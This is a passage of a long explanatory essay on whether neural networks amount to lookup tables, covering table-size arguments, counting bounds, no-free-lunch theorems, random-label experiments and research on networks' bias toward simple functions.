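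julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that nobody can observe how the table behaves, because nobody can build it. Pythia-12b, a fairly small open language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes. With 50,688 tokens and a window of 2,048, its table would hold 50,688²⁰⁴⁹ probabilities, or 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes at eight bytes each. So anyone who meets such answers in real life can infer that the system behind them has some structure. A comment under the essay, written from the standpoint of the paper's author, answers that a counterexample needs a clear definition and not a budget, and that the network with one hidden layer could stand in for the table anyway. The second point is weaker than it looks, since the approximation theorem puts no limit on how wide that network would have to be. The first is fair for a claim about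 what behaviour alone can prove. It has less force for a claim about how an actual network works, because the actual network is not the table.

### A table made from an intelligent program

Block and Hoel both assume that the table itself is not intelligent. McDermott questions this by asking how the entries got there. The philosopher Robert Kirk, whom McDermott quotes, wrote that the work "was done in advance by those who prepared the possible dialogues". But no team of writers could prepare 10⁹⁸⁹ replies to the opening message alone, and McDermott rules out a table made by sentient beings acting out every conversation.

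Suppose instead that cognitive science eventually produces a program that models the human mind. McDermott argues that, in the current state of the science, nobody may assume this is impossible. An automatic procedure could then run the model on every possible conversation and store the replies. Programmers routinely optimise programs this way on a small scale, replacing a calculation with its stored results so that the program runs faster. The eight runs that turned the vote-counting network into the majority table were an optimisation of this kind.

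McDermott argues that anyone willing to grant mental states to the original model should also grant them to the optimised version. The table would have "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan", because it runs out after an hour. He thinks it looks stupid only to people who focus on the small program that fetches the entries and forget the table as a whole.

The reply succeeds against the claim that the table is obviously trivial, since that claim assumes what Block set out to show. But it doesn't establish that the table is intelligent. If intelligence depends on the processing behind an answer, optimisation removes what mattered. A defender of Block can say that making the table involved counting votes, but consulting it doesn't. The two sides disagree about whether earlier work still counts, and the table's existence can't settle that.

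McDermott's question about where the entries come from matters more for trained networks. A table with a sensible answer in every row needs a source for those answers, such as a staff of programmers or a model of the mind. Training supplies a network with answers only for the training rows. Calling the network a store does not explain where its answers on the unseen rows come from, or why so many of them are right.

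### The adding room

The reply from size attacks the table more directly, by arguing that no real system can use a table too large to exist. The computer scientist Hector Levesque made this case against John Searle's Chinese Room in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of rules, and the people outside think the replies come from a native speaker. Searle holds that the person still wouldn't understand Chinese after memorising the whole book. Levesque answers that this depends on the book, and turns to a task for which we can specify the book's contents exactly.

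The person in Levesque's room can't add. Each message is a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the correct reply is their sum. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number selects the chapter, the second selects the section, and the twentieth leads to a single entry, the sum. The person can therefore use Book A to give right answers without adding anything.

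The book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, though the usual estimate is closer to 10⁸⁰. Even with his higher figure, every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sums. A partial book wouldn't work either. Levesque took 10²⁰ entries to be the most anyone could build, and a book of that size would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of including a randomly chosen list.

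Book B is a pamphlet containing a table of the sums of any two digits, with 10 × 10 entries, and four short procedures for using it. One of them adds a digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 158, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. Looking up 1 and 5 gives 06, so the next digit is 6 and there is nothing to carry. Looking up 1 and 0 gives 01, so the first digit is 1 and the answer is 165. The other procedures repeat this for all twenty digits in a column and then for all ten columns, carrying what is left over from each column to the next. The whole sum takes 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries.

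Levesque maintains that someone who follows Book B is adding, even if they have never heard of addition. Most people learn to add in much the same way. The size of the table inside the method does not determine whether someone is adding. Another book could use a 100 × 100 table to handle two columns at a time. A third could repeatedly consult a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which amounts to adding in base ten billion. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, someone who looked up the answer on this device in one step would not be adding. The procedures that count as addition break the problem into pieces, look up the pieces and combine the results, and they work for longer lists with little change. Book A, by contrast, would have to grow by a factor of ten billion for each additional number.

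Levesque concludes from this that nobody can produce the sums on this scale without adding, and that producing good conversation by trickery is even less plausible. The first half of the argument, that Book A can't exist, follows from arithmetic. The second half rests on a judgement that, if the full table is impossible, any procedure that works for all lists will be one we would call addition. That seems right for sums, where each list has one correct answer and the test can use any list.

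Conversation differs on both counts. Many replies are acceptable, and people ask the same things over and over instead of choosing messages at random, so a partial book could answer a fair share of what they type. Levesque grants that simple tricks are enough for restricted conversations. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, used very simple methods and still convinced some users that it was a psychiatrist. The reply from size therefore gets stronger as the test moves further from anything a designer or a training set could have stored. It is also stronger where the right answer keeps changing. Savova and Peshkin, whom Levesque cites, argue that nobody could fix the entries of a conversation table in advance, because good answers depend on what is happening in the world.

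### Table sizes for language models

The table for black-and-white digit images has 2⁷⁸⁴ rows (about 10²³⁶), which already makes it larger than Book A. Zekri and colleagues describe a language model's table as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is the text in the context window. Their miniature model, with two tokens and a window of three, has 14 states, and its entire behaviour fits in a grid with a row for each current state and a column for each possible next state.

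From the state 01, the model adds a digit, so the next state is 010 or 011. In the state 101 the window is full, so the oldest digit drops out when the new one is added, and the next state is again 010 or 011. Therefore only two entries in each row of the grid can be nonzero, or 28 of the 14 × 14 = 196 entries in total.

Training covered only a small part of this grid. The forty digits in the training sequence provided 37 examples, each with three digits of input, but the rule behind the sequence makes it repeat. If a 1 follows every odd sum and a 0 every even one, a sequence that starts with 001 continues as 001100110011…, which contains only the windows 001, 011, 110 and 100. If the two answers are swapped, at most four of the eight windows still appear. At least ten of the fourteen rows were therefore unseen. The trained model still has entries for those rows, but the existence of the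 grid doesn't show whether they follow the rule. By calculation, the model would spend much more of a very long run in the states from its training data than in other states.

A full-sized model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens has about Tᴷ states and T possible continuations from each, so about Tᴷ⁺¹ entries can differ from zero. For GPT-3 this is the 10⁹⁶³² mentioned earlier, while its training used 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. Even if every training token settled one entry, training would settle only about one entry in 10⁹⁶²⁰.

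The same count for Kimi K3 gives 10 to the power of about 5.47 million. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would be 10 to the power of about 1.05 million full-length texts. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters can't hold a separate answer for each text it might have to continue.

### The counting bound

A short calculation turns this comparison into a proof for networks of any design. Suppose a network has P parameters, each stored in b bits. The parameters take up Pb bits in total, so there are 2ᴾᵇ ways to set them. Each setting gives one function, and some settings may give the same one, so the network can produce at most 2ᴾᵇ different functions.

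A table with n input bits has 2ⁿ rows. Each row can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ different tables. To be able to match every one of them, the network needs at least one bit of parameters per row, so Pb must be at least 2ⁿ.

For three input bits there are 2⁸ = 256 tables, so a network that can produce them all needs at least 8 bits of parameters. For images of 784 binary pixels, it needs at least 2⁷⁸⁴ bits. This is consistent with the equivalence between networks and tables, because the indicator network grows with its table.

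A network of practical size cannot represent every possible lookup table, even for very short inputs. If each of Kimi K3's parameters took 16 bits, they would total about 4.5 × 10¹³ bits. There are about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token inputs. Even if each input needed only a yes-or-no answer, the model's possible parameter settings could match at most one table in 2 to the power of 4.35 × 10¹⁵.

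Allowing some mistakes doesn't greatly reduce the number of parameter bits a network needs. Suppose a network for three input bits may get one of the eight rows wrong. Each function it can produce is then good enough for nine tables: its own and the eight that differ from it in one row. Covering all 256 tables takes at least 256/9 functions, which rounds up to 29, so the network needs at least 5 bits of parameters instead of 8. For large n, a network that may be wrong on a tenth of all rows still needs more than half a bit per row.

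The bound concerns arbitrary tables, nearly all of which look like records of coin tosses. The tables people care about are more regular. For example, the table for a majority vote among 101 judges has 2¹⁰¹ rows, about 2.5 × 10³⁰, but a single threshold unit reproduces it. When a network of modest size gives right answers across an enormous domain, the table must be regular enough to have a short description, and the network's parameters are such a description. The reply from size is sound on this point, but the bound still allows the network to compute any of up to 2ᴾᵇ functions, and it doesn't indicate which of them training will find.

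### Aaronson's caution

Size matters philosophically in Levesque's argument, because he holds that only the short method adds, not the long table. Dowe and Hajek, whom McDermott cites, wanted to add a similar condition to the Turing test, so that only a program of reasonable size could pass. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, accepts the arithmetic but is more careful about what it proves.

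Aaronson assumes that two people would exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table listing every possible history of such an exchange, with the next action for each, would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so no theorem about what computers can compute in principle rules out a program that passes the Turing test. Someone who thinks such a program is impossible has to argue instead that it would need about as many resources as the table, whose number of rows doubles with each additional bit of conversation.

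Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim, and little hope of proving it even if it were true. Mathematicians can't yet prove much better-defined statements, such as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The counting bound proves that most tables need huge networks, but not that any particular table does, so the table of sensible conversations could be an exception. Language models with a few trillion parameters can keep up long conversations, which suggests that the table is an exception, at least approximately.

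Some of Searle's critics also argued that a compact program that converses well must contain representations of abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason, because nothing else would explain how so small a program could do this. Aaronson points out that, on this view, the efficiency of one program would make it conscious while another that gives identical answers would not be. He finds the idea interesting but is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter".

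Hoel rejects this use of size. The only substantial difference Hoel finds between a table and a network with one hidden layer is the degree of compression. Making the network wider or narrower can change the compression without changing any answers, so by the same reasoning as before, compression can't support a testable theory of consciousness. Even if that is right, compression is still relevant to how a network gets its answers, because it rules out a full table. Finding out which mechanism the network uses instead requires evidence from inside it.

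### A store of examples with a matching rule

Stores much smaller than the full table are feasible. A system can keep its training examples and answer each new input by finding the most similar one. At one bit per pixel, the 60,000 training images of MNIST take up 5.9 megabytes. GPT-3's training tokens take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A trained network may keep much less than this, and how much text language models store has to be measured.

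Hoel's November paper names several practical designs that bring a network closer to a table. One retrieves the stored internal state that most resembles the current one. Another, the n-gram model, predicts the next token by counting what followed the last few tokens in the training text. For each length of context, it needs at most one entry per training token. If a combination of tokens never occurred in that text, the model can fall back on a shorter one, so it has an answer for every possible input. Hoel adds that connecting many small tables is not the same as having one big table. Levesque would agree, since Book B is a procedure built around a small table.

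The reply from size doesn't apply to systems of this kind. They are compact and can answer inputs absent from their training, but much of what they do is storage in the ordinary sense. A defender of the storage view can therefore give up the comparison to a table of all conversations and say instead that a language model matches new inputs to old examples in an elaborate way.

Some evidence suggests that plain counting is not enough to account for language models. Zekri and colleagues gave models from 2023 and 2024 prompts containing sequences from Markov chains, and the models learned the chains better than the counting method with the best worst-case guarantee. This weakens the case for the simplest kind of store, but not for more sophisticated ways of matching.

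Compactness does not make the answers right either. A small store could hold only two rows of the majority table, 000 with the answer 0 and 111 with the answer 1, and give every new input the answer of the stored row that differs from it in fewer bits. The input 101 differs from 111 in one bit and from 000 in two, so it gets a 1. This store is right on all six unseen rows because an input is closer to 111 exactly when it has at least two yes votes.

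If the task is instead parity, where the answer is 1 when the number of 1s is odd, the answers for 000 and 111 stay the same. The same two rows and matching rule therefore still fit the training data exactly, but they give the wrong answer on all six unseen rows.

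## Why fitting the training data leaves the other answers open

The failure on parity is one example of a problem for every learner, meaning any procedure that turns training rows into a full table. An exact fit on the training rows is compatible with any answers on the rest. The equivalence between networks and tables holds whatever answers a network gives, so some people think it has no bearing on generalisation.

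### Eight tables that fit the same five rows

Suppose a learner is trained on five rows of the majority table: 000, 001, 010 and 100, each with the answer 0, and 111 with the answer 1. The training data doesn't include the answers for 011, 101 and 110. Each could be 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the table, and all of them fit the training data exactly.

| 011 | 101 | 110 | The answer is 1 when |
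|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | all three judges vote yes (AND) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | the second and third judges vote yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | the first and third judges vote yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | the first and second judges vote yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | the third judge and at least one other vote yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | the second judge and at least one other vote yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | the first judge and at least one other vote yes |
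| 1 | 1 | 1 | at least two judges vote yes (majority) |

AND and majority both fit the five training rows but disagree on every open row, so no one can tell from the training rows which of the two is the target, the table that the examples came from.

The construction with 2n + d parameters shows the same thing in a network. Here n is 5 and d is 3, so it needs 13 parameters. Let the projection be v = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃. The training inputs 000, 100, 010, 001 and 111 then have the values 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7. The desired output for the first four is 0, so their output weights are 0 as well, and only the fifth hidden unit affects the result:

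f = max(0, v − b) / (7 − b)

The construction allows any threshold b between 4 and 7. The three rows missing from the training data, 110, 101 and 011, have the values 3, 5 and 6. If b is 6.5, all three values lie below the threshold, so the network outputs 0 for each row and computes AND. If b is 4.5, the outputs are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, which round to 0, 0 and 1. Both networks fit all five training rows, and the proof gives no reason to choose one threshold over the other.

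The construction can also produce the majority function. With projection weights of −4, −5 and −6, a first threshold of −115 and a second of −7, it gives 1.04 for 011, 1.05 for 101 and 1.06 for 110, all of which round to 1. Since the training rows allow all of these networks, the choice between them must come from the learner's inductive bias.

### A table written by running the network

The equivalence applies to all these networks, and also to a pocket calculator, an untrained network with random parameters, and a program that sorts lists. A program that sorts three digits has a table with 1,000 rows, from 000 to 999. The existence of this table doesn't imply that the program will fail on a list its programmer never tried, nor does it explain why the program succeeds. Since good learners, bad learners and machines that don't learn at all have equivalent tables, having one can't explain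 the difference between them.

"The lookup table" can mean two things, which is why the equivalence can still seem to count against generalisation. Someone can fill in a table from the training data, as in Chatterjee's example with three bits, and guess the remaining rows, or they can record a table by running a trained network on every input. Only the first table relies on luck alone to be right on unseen rows.

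To fill in the whole table for a network trained on the five rows, we have to run the network on the three unseen inputs, 011, 101 and 110. When the target is majority, all three new entries are right if the network outputs 1 each time and wrong if it outputs 0 each time. The table generalises exactly as well as the network because its entries are the network's outputs. Calling the network a table is therefore no reason to expect it to fail on new inputs.

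### No free lunch on the open rows

Suppose the five training rows are all we know about the target, and we treat the eight completions as equally likely. Whatever a learner answers for 011, the answer is correct in four of the eight completions. The same is true of 101 and 110. The learner's expected score on the open rows is therefore one half.

A learner that always chooses majority gets three rows right if the target is majority, two rows right for each of three other targets, one row right for each of another three, and none if the target is AND. Across the eight targets, that is 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 right answers out of 24. A learner that always chooses AND also gets 12, and a learner that tosses coins gets 12 on average.

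The argument works for tables of any size. For any unseen row, we can pair each possible target with the one that differs from it only in that row. Both targets produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for both, which is right for exactly one of them. Averaged over all possible targets, every learner is therefore right half the time on each unseen row.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved the best-known one for learning from examples. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists the theorem's conditions: the examples contain no errors, the score is the share of wrong answers, and only inputs outside the training set count. The last condition is essential because, if training inputs counted, a learner that reproduces its training rows would beat one that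 ignores them.

Wolpert applied the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners. Cross-validation trains each learner on part of the training data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that does worst. Loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many targets as it loses on. The three open rows illustrate how this can happen. Always choosing majority beats always choosing AND on the four targets with at least two 1s in those rows, and loses on the other four.

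David Hume argued in 1739 that seeing two things occur together, however often, gives us no reason to infer anything about cases we haven't seen. The theorem makes this point exact for finite tables.

### Targets that are not coin tosses

The proof depends on averaging over all targets with equal weight, but the targets people need to learn don't arise this way. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection precise using the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. There are few short programs, so at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of all strings of a given length can have a program at least k bits shorter than themselves. For a table with 128 rows, at most one answer column in 134 million has a program at least 28 bits shorter than the column. Almost all the tables in an equal-weight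 average therefore lack any pattern, and in those tables the training rows carry no information about the rest.

Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether real data look like this. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a plain list of their labels takes about 166,000 bits. A trained network can shorten the list because it gives each class a probability, and a label with probability p can be encoded in about log₂(1/p) bits, or 0.15 bits at 90%. Decoding the list also requires the network, so the total includes the network's compressed size. For CIFAR-10, its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100 and most of a range of datasets from other fields, the total was still well below the size of the plain list. Labels chosen at random would almost never compress this much.

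Goldblum and colleagues also trained image networks on records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, with the columns arranged as if they were pixels. The networks still found compact solutions that worked on new records, so their success was not due only to a good match with photographs. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short formulas. This tendency was stronger in its larger versions, and it appeared even in language models with random parameters.

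The theorem still holds, but it is less troubling in practice because real targets are far more regular than functions drawn uniformly at random. Networks favour regular functions, so their bias can match these targets. However, it is an assumption about the world that future data will be as regular as past data, and past success supports it only for someone who already accepts inference from past to future, which Hume questioned. An explanation of why networks generalise therefore needs to include both the regularity of the targets and the bias of the learner, neither of which is part of the equivalence with lookup tables.

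Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) instead object to the theorem's picture of a learner as something that receives only data, so that any bias must be built in and needs its own justification. Many standard methods also take a model as input, that is, a set of assumptions that the user chooses for the task. For the vote, the model might be that the judges are interchangeable, which leaves only two of the eight completions, AND and majority. One more example, such as 011 with the answer 1, then settles the other two rows. Without the model, the same example would leave four completions and give no information about 101 or 110.

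On this account, a method is justified relative to its model. If the assumption about the judges is true, choosing the table that satisfies it and fits the data is a good way to learn. This is more useful to a statistician who writes the assumptions down than to researchers studying a large neural network, who have to find out its assumptions by experiment.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues used an experiment on CIFAR-10 to rule out the obvious explanation that networks generalise because they can't represent every table. If a network could produce only regular functions, an exact fit on the training rows would be good evidence that it had found the right one. They trained several kinds of network on the 50,000 training images with their true labels, then gave every image a random label and trained again without changing the networks or the training settings.

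| Network | Labels | Right on training images | Right on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | random | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, guessing scores about 10%. Inception and AlexNet are designs for image recognition, and the version of Inception in the experiment had about 1.65 million parameters. At 32 bits each, those parameters hold about 300 times as much information as the list of labels, so some setting of them should fit random labels. It was surprising that ordinary training found such a setting, and that it took only a few times longer than with true labels.

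Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, and their error on test images rose steadily with the share that was random. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, the networks fitted that too. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger version of Inception learned 95.2% of the random labels.

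The networks in the two Inception rows have the same expressive power and both fit their training data exactly, but one scores 86% on new images and the other 10%, so neither property can explain the higher score. The usual precautions against fitting noise don't explain much of it either. Training on randomly cropped versions of the images and penalising large weights raised the score with true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. That gain is useful, but small compared with the gap between 10% and 86%.

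### Counting functions and weighting them

The experiment was an embarrassment for a family of theorems that estimate generalisation from the number of functions a learner can produce. The simplest of these takes a few lines to prove. Suppose a learner can choose from N functions and finds one that fits m independently drawn examples exactly. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs passes m such examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any of the N functions is this bad and still passes is therefore at most N·e^(−εm). If we are willing to be misled with probability δ, we can set this equal to δ and solve for ε. The error rate on new inputs is then at most

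(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 64 examples, 1,000 functions and δ = 5%, this guarantees an error rate of at most about 15.5%. But a network for seven input bits that can produce every table has N = 2¹²⁸, which raises the limit to 143% and makes the guarantee worthless. More refined theorems replace N with other measures of how many labellings a network can fit. These fail too, because the networks in the experiment can fit practically every labelling.

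We can avoid this while keeping every function available. Before seeing the data, we give each function f a weight P(f), with all weights adding up to 1, and divide the permitted risk δ among the functions in proportion to their weights. The same proof then works with ln(1/P(f)) in place of ln N. A function with weight 1/1,000 gets the 15.5% guarantee even if the learner could have chosen any of the 2¹²⁸ tables.

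The weighted bound also separates true labels from random ones. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to label 64 different rows, and each function agrees with exactly one of them. Because the weights add up to 1, the functions that fit a given labelling have a combined weight of 2⁻⁶⁴ on average. Whatever weights we choose, the bound on the error rate for typical random labels is no lower than about 74%, which is worse than guessing. The bound can be far lower for true labels if a function with a large weight fits them.

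Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old bounds of this type already account for the random-label experiment, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In practice, the weight can be based on file size, so that a function that takes C bits to describe gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᶜ. A network that fits the data and compresses to a small file then has a guaranteed limit on its error on new data, however many parameters it started with. Wilson cites a bound of this kind for CIFAR-10, under which a model with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

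Wilson calls the underlying principle a soft inductive bias. A soft bias ranks functions without excluding any, whereas a hard restriction rules some out. A learner restricted to functions that treat the judges alike could not fit data that gave a 1 for 011 and a 0 for 101. A learner with only a soft bias towards those functions would still fit the data, using a function that treats the judges differently.

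Neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise exactly and also generalise well on regular data. Wilson fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. When the points lie on a straight line, the result is a straight line, because the higher terms are penalised more and aren't needed. When the points are pure noise, the same model passes through every one of them. Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that involves no neural network.

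This answers the charge that the random-label result contradicts learning theory, but it explains less about training. The bound uses the file size of an already trained network, so it certifies the result without explaining why training arrives at compressible functions. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to compress even better than smaller ones. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory of the training process to eventually answer such questions, but describe present understanding as "primitive".

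### What random parameters compute

One way to measure a network's bias is to set its parameters at random, without training, and see which functions it computes. An example small enough to work through by hand is a single threshold unit that outputs 1 if a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃ is greater than t, where each weight is 1 or 2 and the threshold t is 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 or 5.5. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 settings, and 21 of them fit the five training rows.

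| Weights | Thresholds that fit | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 and 2.5 | majority once, AND once |
| one 2 and two 1s (three orders) | 2.5 and 3.5 | AND three times, three others once each |
| two 2s and one 1 (three orders) | 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 | majority three times, AND three times, three others once each |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 | majority twice, AND twice |

The unit can compute all eight completions, but nine of the 21 settings that fit the training data compute AND and six compute majority, while each of the other six completions has only one. Picking one of these settings uniformly at random therefore gives AND 43% of the time and majority 29% of the time, whereas picking uniformly among the completions would give each 12.5% of the time. The bias towards AND comes only from the larger number of parameter settings that compute it.

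The share of random settings that produce a function f is called the prior over functions, again written P(f). It can serve as the weight in the bound above because it doesn't depend on the training data. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) estimated this prior for networks with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. The full table has 2⁷ = 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random settings, ran each resulting network on all 128 inputs and counted how often each table appeared.

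Some functions turned up repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The frequencies followed a formula in which the r-th most common function has a probability of 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common function appears in about one draw in 89. If the formula also holds for the rarest functions, which no experiment could observe, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

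The common functions were all simple. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 answers as a string and used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build up a string from left to right. A string of 128 zeros needs far fewer patterns than a record of 128 coin tosses. They needed a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible to compute in general, and several other measures gave similar results.

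The trained networks also generalised well on simple targets and badly on complex ones. This is consistent with the bias explaining generalisation, but doesn't prove it. With ReLU units, the prior hardly depends on how one draws the parameters, so some other feature of these networks might have been responsible.

### Turning the bias down

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*), whose title refers to the principle of preferring simpler explanations. They replaced the ReLU with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, and used ten hidden layers of 40 units. They drew the starting weights from a bell curve and changed its width, σ. At σ = 1 the prior is almost the same as for ReLU networks. A larger σ gives larger weights, which make small differences between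 inputs grow from layer to layer, until similar inputs no longer tend to get the same answer.

In infinitely wide and deep networks with infinitely large weights, all functions become equally likely and the bias disappears. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, derives this from earlier results. Increasing the width σ of the weight distribution therefore weakens the preference for simple functions without changing the layers, the units or the number of parameters.

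For each target function, Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 64 randomly chosen rows until it got them all right, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this 1,000 times per target from different random starting weights. The training data fit with any of the 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, ways to fill in the 64 test rows. For comparison, an unbiased learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on any target.

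The networks with σ = 1 made few errors on simple targets. Those with σ = 8 fitted the training rows just as exactly but made many more errors on the same targets. Both did poorly on the most complex targets. As expected, the most common function found with σ = 1 was usually simpler than the target, while the functions found with σ = 8 were usually more complex. The only deliberate difference between the two groups was the scale of the starting weights, so this is much stronger evidence for the role of the bias than the 2018 experiments provided.

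Even at σ = 8, the networks are still biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest ones are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This isn't enough to make a simple function the likely result, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. This is nearly what happens at σ = 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level of complexity grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions 100 bits more complex are together about a million times as likely. The completions that fit the training rows are then more likely to be complex than simple.

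In a further test with 100 training rows, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit, then raised the limit. The unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to the limit, as expected from the bound based on counting functions. The error of the σ = 1 networks hardly changed once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, because they rarely produced the additional functions. These networks show the soft bias that Wilson describes, and they are small enough for it to be measured.

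The prior comes from random parameters, but real networks get theirs from training. Mingard and colleagues tested whether the prior alone could predict the results of training. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit a random training set. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all rows fits 64 random examples only about once in 850 tries. The predictions matched the main pattern of what training found, for simple and complex targets and for both values of σ. In this setting, training seems to reach each function about as often as random draws would if one kept only those that fit. If so, the bias comes mostly from how parameters map to functions and less from the training procedure.

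Mingard and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights again led to more errors on test images, even though the networks fitted the training data exactly. On MNIST, the advantage of σ = 1 shrank when they randomised a quarter or half of the labels, which makes the target more complex. Nobody can calculate the probabilities of whole functions for systems of this size, so the argument here depends on their resemblance to the seven-bit networks.

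These results have two limits. The test rows were a random half of the table, so a typical test row had three or four training rows that differed from it by a single bit, and withholding a whole region of inputs would be a harder test. The experiments also address why networks generalise at all, but not why some generalise better than others. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the plain network scored 52% on CIFAR-10 and Inception scored 86%, and a general preference for simple functions doesn't explain that difference. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from further biases that arise during training.

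### Targets on which the bias hurts

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner that beats chance on simple targets must fall below chance on others. The shortfall on each target can be tiny if it is spread over many targets. If a learner is right on 90% of unseen rows for one target in a million, its average accuracy on the remaining targets needs to be only 0.00004 percentage points below chance. But the shortfall can also be concentrated on a target that people care about.

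In parity, for example, changing any single bit of the input changes the answer, so a network that tends to give similar inputs the same answer will be systematically wrong. The 2023 preprint reports that networks with σ = 1, trained on 16 of the 32 rows of five-bit parity, did worse than chance on the other 16. With seven bits and 100 of the 128 rows, they learned parity well, possibly because so few rows were left out of training.

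Networks can also generalise poorly on a target with a short description. One of the five-bit targets had the answer column 1001 repeated eight times, so the answer is 1 when the last two bits are equal. This rule is easy to state and has low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but it never appeared in 100 million random draws, and the networks did not generalise well on it from 16 rows. In the seven-bit version, 100 of the 128 rows were again enough for them to generalise well. The functions that are simple for a network are only partly the same as those that are simple for a person or a compression program.

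A preference for simplicity can also go wrong when the training data contain an easy substitute for the real task. A network that should tell cows from camels could do well on its training photographs by distinguishing grass from sand. Test images from the same source wouldn't expose the problem, because the cows in them would be standing on grass too. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems, such as those evolution took millions of years to solve, are unlikely to have trivial solutions, and that a simple function which appears to solve one probably relies on superficial features. It proposes using a small network to detect such shortcuts. If the small network can do the task, the dataset may contain one.

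The bias can produce wrong answers even in the three-bit example. The answers for AND form the string 00000001 and those for majority form 00010111, so AND is the simpler table by the Lempel-Ziv measure. A learner that favours simple tables will complete the five training rows as AND, and if the judges decide by majority, it will be wrong on all three open rows. The threshold unit with 48 settings has the same bias, but more weakly. If the target is majority, a random choice among the unit's 21 fitting settings is right on only 43% of the open rows, on average. Adding 011 with the answer 1 to the training rows leaves nine fitting settings, six of which compute majority, and raises the average on the two remaining rows to 78%.

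## Whether memorising and generalising exclude each other

Some ways of storing training data give right answers on most unseen inputs. A single table filled in from the examples can't do this except by luck. People who call a network mere storage, and many who object to that description, assume that the same limit applies to anything a system has memorised.

### Layers of small tables

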